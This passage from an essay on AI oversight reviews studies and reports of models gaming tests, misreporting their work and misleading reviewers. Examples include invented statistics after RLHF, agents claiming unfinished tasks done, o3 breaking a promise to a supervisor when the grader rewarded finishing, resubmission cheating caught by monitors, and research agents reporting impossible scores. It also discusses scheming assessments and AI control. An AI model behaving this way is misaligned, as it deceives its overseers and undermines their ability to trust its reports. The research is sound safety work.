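One way to reduce the bias is to replace "Which answer is better?" with a rubric, a list of specific questions about each piece of work. A rubric for research reports could ask how many variants the author tried, and a report that presented the best of 20 without disclosing the number would lose points. This should help with omissions in particular, because the rater knows what to look for. But somebody has to think of each question beforehand, and a model in training may learn to produce text that only appears to satisfy it. Specific questions also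 don't make raters check. The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment were asked specifically about factual errors and still missed most of those in confident text.

Expert raters are probably the most direct way to increase a, at least if they have enough time, because they know what a good answer should contain and can recognise faults such as test data leaking into a method. But they are too expensive to use for every comparison, and they make mistakes too. The experts who rated AI-written research ideas were too optimistic until other researchers had tried the ideas out. As a compromise, companies could have experts rate mainly the pairs in which the less polished answer could be the sounder one, since these are the most useful for telling a from b. Choosing those pairs would also take some judgement.

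The last option is to leave raters out and reward results that a computer can check, such as a correct final answer in maths or a program that passes its tests. Confident prose doesn't affect whether a number matches the answer key, so b is close to zero. For tasks with good checks, this seems clearly better than asking people which answer they prefer.

A checkable reward is still limited by the quality of its check. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and Lamparth and colleagues' argument about misplaced corrections applies to checkable rewards too. Doing well on one check can also make a model less useful. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the first-round model that scored best on a maths competition ranked eighth of ten with voters, partly because its long hidden reasoning sometimes used up the space for the answer.

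The choice of check matters even more for research. Rewarding the measured gain would give the report on the best of 20 variants 1.9 points, and that number would be accurate. If the reward were instead based on a rerun of the winning variant on new data, the report would get zero on average, though the rerun would require one more experiment.

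## Whether training on approval makes errors harder to see

A reward that overvalues polish will produce more polished work, but reviewers might notice the extra polish and discount it. Testing whether training the model makes its errors harder to catch requires showing reviewers wrong outputs from before and after training and counting how many they approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, still the best-known experiment on the question.

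The experiment used two small language models, one trained on a reading task and the other on a programming task. In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and it had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

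### Three rewards and two groups of reviewers

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of question and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this crude reward and reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between reviewers.

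Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They could see the whole passage but had only three minutes. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

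| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved, rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers choosing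 between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The reviewers don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the reward, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

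Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding true correctness and had people review 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, were therefore probably responsible for the larger increase. But in the reading task, rewarding only the right answer led to explanations that were generally unconvincing and left reviewers unsure.

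### How wrong outputs got past the reviewers

Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot. In one, the model began by defending answer A and ended up defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their causal mistakes were subtler. The evidence was also more convincing, though the model had made some of it up. For a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model invented statistics to support the wrong answer, and a reviewer wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

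The trained model used both invented quotations and real ones taken out of context. A reviewer can catch an invented quotation by checking it against the passage, but one taken out of context is harder to catch because it does appear there.

After training on approval, the model's wrong programs were less polished, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model was also less likely to write code that would obviously crash on unusual inputs, which many reviewers looked for first.

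Rewarding approval favours whatever gets past the reviewers' usual checks. That isn't always polished work, and for these programs, unreadable code worked well.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had identified bad code almost perfectly when researchers deliberately trained a model to write it, but here the method did little better than chance. This fits the idea that work can mislead without an intention to deceive, although one detector's failure is weak evidence for it.

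### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model as a first step towards building on this work. At first they got the same pattern, with accuracy falling slightly as the reward rose. But each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

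They found a likely cause in the code. Training cut each story to about its first 482 tokens, although the model could have handled 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it couldn't check the answer against the story. The main way for the model to earn more reward was therefore to argue more persuasively.

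Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, which required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also asked the language model to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. Accuracy reached over 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment.

To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues brought back the missing information problem but kept the newer model and new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline. They say elsewhere that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern, but this run seems to contradict that.

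They did not repeat the human study or retrain the model with the task-specific reward. Each of their runs needed eight GPUs for about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget. They made only some smaller checks on the programming task. The original code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to review. But they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

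### The reply, and what survives

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that real raters don't have time to read a long text for every answer they judge, so a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates them. They also said that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

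Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these limits. This isn't quite true, because an appendix table lists the inputs for the reading task and the story isn't among them. But few readers would have noticed, and the paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since many raters are in a hurry. It is much less convincing for the model being trained, because a company that wants a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them in full. Correctness rose when the researchers rewarded it directly, so the shortened stories may not have ruled out all improvement, assuming that run used them too. But the shortened stories still made persuasion a far easier way to earn reward than accuracy.

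The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people on this kind of task. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that systems trained on feedback from users have already done so. They question how strong the effect is in standard training with paid raters.

The human results still hold for the particular models tested, and the programming result is mostly unaffected. The corrected reading experiment doesn't settle whether training makes errors harder to see, because nobody measured how often people approved the remaining wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong before training and reviewers approve 46.7% of those, or about 23. If training reduces the wrong answers to 28 but reviewers approve 70.2% of them, about 20 still get through. If the false positive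 rate stayed at 46.7%, only about 13 would. The trained model would be more useful in both cases, but its errors would be much harder to catch in the first. Having people review the corrected model's wrong answers would show which case is closer to the truth.

A narrower claim survives, which is that training on a judge's approval can make a model's errors more convincing if the model can't easily do the task and the judge can't check the result. The claim doesn't fit reading questions well when the full text is available. It better fits hard-to-supervise tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, but the study didn't include any. Fluri also co-wrote *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of misaligned AI need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.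 The study discussed here would have benefited from an earlier check of its code.

### One researcher's experience with newer agents

The models in that dispute are tiny and obsolete, and much of the evidence about newer ones is informal. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes his work, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave them large tasks that were hard to check and let them run unsupervised for long periods. He found that they oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. In his experience, AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check.

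For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program switch to another job while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model's summary described the leftover functions as there for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really converted the program, it replied that it hadn't.

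He says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear and obviously intentional lies. But when he required agents to output a sentence confirming that they had completed a checklist, they sometimes output it when they hadn't completed the checklist.

Separate AI reviewers helped, but the write-ups often persuaded them, and they occasionally missed cheating even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that type. Runs with cheating got less done but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress. Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if its agents had used AI reviews to decide what to work on. If so, approval can become a less reliable sign of good work even without training, as it did when Miyai and colleagues' agent raised its review score by inventing experiments.

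### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He guesses that the models have picked up a messy collection of habits that earned reward in training, where graders often couldn't tell whether a hard-to-check task had gone well. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging their work.

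Suppose, for example, that the last part of a task is difficult. An honest attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise fails visibly, earning no reward. If the model quietly skips that part, the grader notices only 30% of the time. Attempting it earns full reward 50% of the time and skipping it 70%, so training will favour skipping. The grader would have to notice more than half of the omissions to reverse this.

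Some of what he saw may have other explanations. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle. It may have learned to do this because running out of space in training meant failing the task. Some mistakes may just reflect a lack of ability.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost eliminated. Both forecasts allow for harder tasks as models improve. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist in work where experts often disagree and a quick check doesn't help.

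Readers disagreed about how alarming this is. One, who works at an AI company, liked the essay but thought it should have said more about what hasn't gone wrong. This reader believed that current models don't scheme or strategically cover up their mistakes, and that they generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he thought some models might try to work out what their graders want. Another reader thought Greenblatt was being too generous, because the behaviour looked to them like a model trying its best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. Others questioned whether some of these failures were about alignment or just ability.

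The essay is useful as evidence mainly for its detail. Greenblatt didn't systematically count failures or compare models from before and after training, and he says his unusual way of using AI probably makes these problems more common. Both models are also several versions old. The drop in Gray Swan's cheating rates from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 fits his forecast of improvement. But cheating is usually easier to notice than overselling, and newer agents still overstated their results in Epoch AI's test.

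### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They tested one part of this explanation, the claim that training can teach a model to pursue the grader's verdict over what its users or developers want. This is normally hard to observe because the two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

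The researchers created a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences by giving the model false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy switched to the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader. Describing only the grader's preference would not have distinguished following the grader from following users, since a model might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

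They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that did not include safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers. The trend toward the grader was strong in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

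Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
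|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it did poorly on the model trained to please users, which often appeared to favour the grader. They also tested two models that another team had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. In one test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

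This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways, and the method took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. The grader in the documents was an automated program, not a person giving approval.

The study didn't measure whether errors became harder to see. Training a model to satisfy a grader would do little harm if the grader caught every fault. But if the grader ran only two easy tests, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, the model could get approval for a program that passes those two and fails most of the rest.

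## Supervising research done by AI

AI companies want AI systems to take over much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend and how to tell whether it does. The main reason is that safety research will fall behind if it still depends on a small number of people while agents help build more capable models. But if AI does the safety research, people will also have to judge AI-written reports on whether the next model is safe to release.

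Bowkis and colleagues describe a typical version of the plan. A developer first checks that its current agents aren't scheming, then uses them to help study the next generation. If the evidence looks good, the developer also uses that generation to help study the one after it. People hand over more of the research each time. Every round ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal report or just the judgement of somebody who has read the research.

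The plan could fail because the agents sabotage it, or because nobody finds a way to make the new model safe. In the second case, the developer at least knows the plan has failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a third case, in which the research is honest and convincing but wrong.

### How honest research could reach the wrong verdict

They start from the problem that a developer can't give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. That judgement is hard to supervise. Research on making models more capable involves fewer such judgements, because researchers can usually train a model, run a benchmark and try again.

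At first, people would still make the biggest judgements themselves. But even an agent with a fairly mechanical job, such as searching a model for bad behaviour, has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. Those decisions affect what the experiment can show.

Agents that learn from people's verdicts on such tasks will also learn people's mistakes, and the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers overlook. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. After review, 90% of the remaining errors are of the second kind. If training on the reviewers' verdicts then eliminates the first kind, reviewers will find far fewer faults than before and may conclude that the agent has become reliable. The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. The best-known experiment on it,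 the one with the shortened stories, didn't involve research.

Reviewers also know where to look because they have seen other people's mistakes, but an agent's mistakes may be different. The file named `scheming_test.py` is an obvious example, because its name reveals that it is a test. Less obviously, a test written by an AI system might reveal that it is a test even if the file has a neutral name, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. Few human reviewers would think to check for that.

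More research also means more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will probably catch a smaller share of them. Agents may eventually invent their own measures of safety, and a flaw in one would then affect every later study that tries to improve scores on it. Bowkis and colleagues add that much more capable systems may use arguments that people can't follow at all, though this is the most speculative part of the case.

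Ordinary science has survived plenty of bad judgement because later work often corrects it. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The belief did little harm in the meantime. But a wrong judgement about a powerful AI model could lead a company to release the model before anyone finds the mistake.

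All this is an argument about what could happen, with no estimate of how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the experts rejected both of the agents' papers, but they had already worked on the same question, which few reviewers will have done.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies each look for signs of scheming in a new model, and none finds any. A safe model would always pass, while a scheming model would pass any one study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. If the model was equally likely to be safe or scheming before the studies, the chance that it is scheming is now about 0.1%.

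Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 50% chance of being true. The studies all detect scheming if the assumption is true and all miss it if it is false. A scheming model still passes each study half the time, so each study on its own is as informative as before, but the model now passes either all ten or none. Ten passes therefore only double the odds that the model is not scheming, to 2 to 1, which leaves a 33% chance that it is. Someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 340.

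Even a milder doubt about the assumption limits how much evidence the studies can provide. Suppose the assumption is 90% likely to be true and, if it is, each study independently has a 50% chance of catching a scheming model. Ten passes then raise the odds that the model isn't scheming to about 9.9 to 1. A thousand passes couldn't raise them above 10 to 1, because a scheming model would pass every study if the assumption were false. At that point, one study that tests the assumption is more useful than any number of further studies that rely on it.

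Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. They expect shared assumptions to be a worse problem when AI does the research, because copies of one model share their training as well as their methods. Some connections between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared technique, but others involve three or more papers at once. If two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the results match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Someone who compared all 45 pairs among ten papers could miss a connection like that.

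People have made this kind of mistake without AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks valued bundles of mortgages using correlations from years in which house prices had only risen. The mathematics was fine, but many more borrowers defaulted together than the models allowed for.

A developer could have an agent pick out a few key papers for people to study closely. People would then have fewer connections to consider, but they would have to trust the agent's choice.

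### Is plausible but wrong research the main danger?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a blunter version of this argument more than a year earlier, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025). He was criticising work on AI control, which tries to prevent disasters even if AI systems deliberately work against the people using them. He thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the first very useful systems matter mainly because they might help make it safe. In the scenario he considers typical, a company asks such a system how to make superintelligence safe and gets "slop", an answer that looks fine at first glance. The company can't safely test the answer on a superintelligence, so it mistakes it for a solution and goes ahead.

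Wentworth doesn't think the obvious precautions would help much. If researchers ask the system to criticise its own proposal, they may get reassuring arguments with subtle holes, because finding arguments that satisfy them is easier than solving the problem. They could also show that the system isn't scheming, but that wouldn't establish that its proposal works.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control research, replied that this was a reasonable account of the limitations of control but a poor reason to give it less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks it is clearly worth stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research. He also supports work on getting useful research out of models that aren't scheming, but regards it as a separate problem. He and Wentworth mainly disagree about how much of the risk comes from early systems scheming. Eight months later,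 Wentworth noted that they had never really debated this.

Other critics question the idea of slop itself. One objection is that an AI system that produces slop just doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas are bad, its ideas for building better AI should be bad too, so it shouldn't be able to produce a superintelligence. On this view, the underlying problem is that people can build a superintelligence by trial and error but can't make one safe that way, so it hardly matters whether AI assistants give a convincing wrong answer or say they don't know, because somebody will build a superintelligence anyway.

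The first part of this objection seems weak. A company can try 20 ideas for training a better model, measure the results and discard 19, so even a system with mostly bad ideas can speed up that work. The company can't test safety ideas as quickly if their flaws only appear in much more capable models. Whether the second part holds depends on the company. An answer of "I don't know" might persuade a cautious company to wait, whereas a convincing wrong answer would remove its reason for waiting. A reckless company might ignore either answer.

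A more hopeful reply is that readers will learn to discount AI research. They would know that some of it is slop but not which parts, so it would change their minds less than human work does. Millions of AI-written papers might then be worth only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would be lost productivity, with some overconfidence but no general deception.

This is probably right about how people will treat a single AI-written paper, given that employers stopped trusting tailored job applications. But discounting each paper isn't enough if the papers share an assumption. In the extreme version of the ten-study example, all ten studies together are worth only 2 to 1, so a reader would get the right answer by letting each study multiply the odds by about 1.07 instead of 2. If agents then produced 100 such studies, the same discount would bring the reader back to 1,024 to 1,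 although the evidence would still be worth only 2 to 1. The reader needs to discount the whole collection, and to do that well, they need to know what the studies have in common.

### Research that experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic, at least about part of the problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new experiments and mathematics have helped experts agree on a lot. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people can't check the answer when they need it, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing.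 Their long-running disagreements suggest that they aren't very good at this.

Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be checked, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because other physicists could test it.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and anyone with a suitable model can repeat the experiment or vary it. He therefore suggests automating this kind of research first and using it to improve how people evaluate the rest. Agents could write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who miss the flaws, and test which kinds of AI assistance let those people find them. Researchers could also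 train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. The results would be evidence about how well it does on problems they can't check.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about that last step. Suppose a developer wants an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting something other than honesty. The developer could find this out by evaluating the agent's experiments directly, but it used the prediction task because those experiments are too hard to evaluate.

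Another criticism is that normal science already depends on judgements that are hard to check. One critic gave the example of two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both results. According to the critic, one experiment measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells, which isn't the same as reabsorption. Carlsmith answers that further experiments can test this explanation once somebody suggests it. That seems right, but it only helps if somebody makes the suggestion. When an AI reviewer claims that a paper has overlooked nothing, the researcher has no specific suggestion to test, so the claim is hard to check.

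Carlsmith agrees that turning many experiments into one verdict on safety is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. But his reasons for optimism about experiments don't apply to the step that went wrong in the ten-study example.

### Automated research on measurable failures

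A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program shows how well agents can do when that step is mostly absent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They chose this task partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, since they could use benchmarks chosen beforehand to judge whether a fix worked.

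Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper matched the code. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and build on them, but they never saw the test questions.

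The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. It is averaged over the benchmarks in a way that gives zero if any of them fails to improve. The table shows the best result Chen and colleagues report for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
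| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
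| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The percentages come from different benchmarks and models, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the two lowest scores are for sycophancy and concealed uncertainty, which are among the failures most likely to mislead a reviewer.

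Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents typically tried more than 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of that many noisy scores also inflates the result, as in the best-of-20 example, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, so trying many methods is an advantage of using agents.

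### What a held-out benchmark can show

To check whether the improvements were real, the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen once in 1,024 times. The trained models also did better in nearly all of the automated audits, in which another AI model invents new situations to try to provoke the bad behaviour. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

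Some hidden benchmarks were closer to the visible ones than others. For power seeking, the hidden test was a different set of games from the same collection. For prompt injection, it was a different kind of task, in which the model uses tools, so success on it is better evidence that the fix works generally.

However, all ten results depend on the assumption that a model that behaves well on these tests will also behave well in use. The hidden benchmarks can't test that assumption, because they don't measure behavior in use either. Claude models also did the research, approved the code, and ran and judged the audits, so they may miss the same problems at each stage.

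The check on general ability is a small example of how results can mislead when each is judged separately. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. An appendix to the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each method passed because the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop is conclusive, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The researchers acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse. The later version says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability, and replaces "Reliably" in the title with the more modest "Well-characterized".

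The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. This is reassuring about these agents, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

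In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training. This is closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a current model is helping to make its successor safe. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the automated audits, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than in the main experiment, where nobody used the audits to choose the methods.

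An earlier project shows why success on unseen tasks may not be enough. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic tested the two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't seen, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

The August study is good evidence that agents can do useful safety research when people already know what to measure. It doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who write about how to decide what to measure and what the results mean when taken together. As Chen and colleagues point out, agents have nothing to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

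Testing the harder claim requires research questions that are difficult to judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects that the models haven't seen, or problems that only specialists can judge. They also propose telling an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, then counting how many of the errors reviewers find with AI help. These would include errors in how the papers fit together, which the August study wasn't designed to measure.

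## Checking the records, the code and the author

A finished paper can leave out facts that are easy to find in its code or logs. Luo and colleagues saw this when they gave two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, an invented task in which a program had to classify strings of coloured shapes. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a legitimate method should not have scored much above 80% or 70%. In 4 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%.

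The explanation for these scores was in the code. The system had often used only part of the data the researchers provided, or generated its own, and its papers didn't always mention this. A reviewer who didn't know about the reversed answers would have taken an impossible score of 100% for an excellent result.

A paper also names only the datasets its author chose, not the options passed over. When Agent Laboratory chose from a list of 20 datasets, it took the first four in 82% of cases, however the researchers ordered the list. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups when it could see earlier methods' scores, and 18% when it couldn't.

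Readers of the paper also can't see that both systems prefer experiments with strong test results. Luo and colleagues rearranged the test scores of five candidate experiments so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that candidate before the change but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI checker could find such faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave the checker, a Gemini model from mid-2025, a description of the fault, rules for recognising it, and either the project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. The checker then answered yes or no to whether the project had the fault.

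| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, paper alone | Faults found, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage (test data used in training) | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse (picking a flattering measure) | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Selective reporting of test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
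| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47.0% | 78.3% |

With the paper alone, the checker did about as well as a coin toss, even though its instructions told it exactly what to look for. The logs and code helped with every fault. They also reduced false alarms, the share of sound projects that the checker flagged, from 44.3% to 30.0%. (Luo and colleagues call this the false positive rate. In the sense used here, the share of faulty projects that got past the checker, the false positive rate fell from 53.0% to 21.7%.)

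The best-of-20 report shows why the log matters for detecting selective reporting. By the usual 5% standard, a gain of about 1.6 points would be surprising from a single try, but the best of 20 tries would have to gain about 2.8. A reviewer with the log can count the tries and see that a 1.9-point gain is unsurprising for the best of 20.

Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers built the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant leakage, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, nobody could have detected the leak better than chance by reading it. This is realistic, since an author who hasn't noticed a leak won't mention it. But planted leaks may be easier to find in the code than natural ones.

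The 30% false alarm rate would also be a bigger nuisance in practice, where fewer than half of projects have any given fault. If 10 out of 100 projects had selectively reported results, the checker would flag about 7 of them and 24 of the 90 sound ones. Someone would have to look at all 31 flagged projects, and more than three quarters of the flags would be mistaken.

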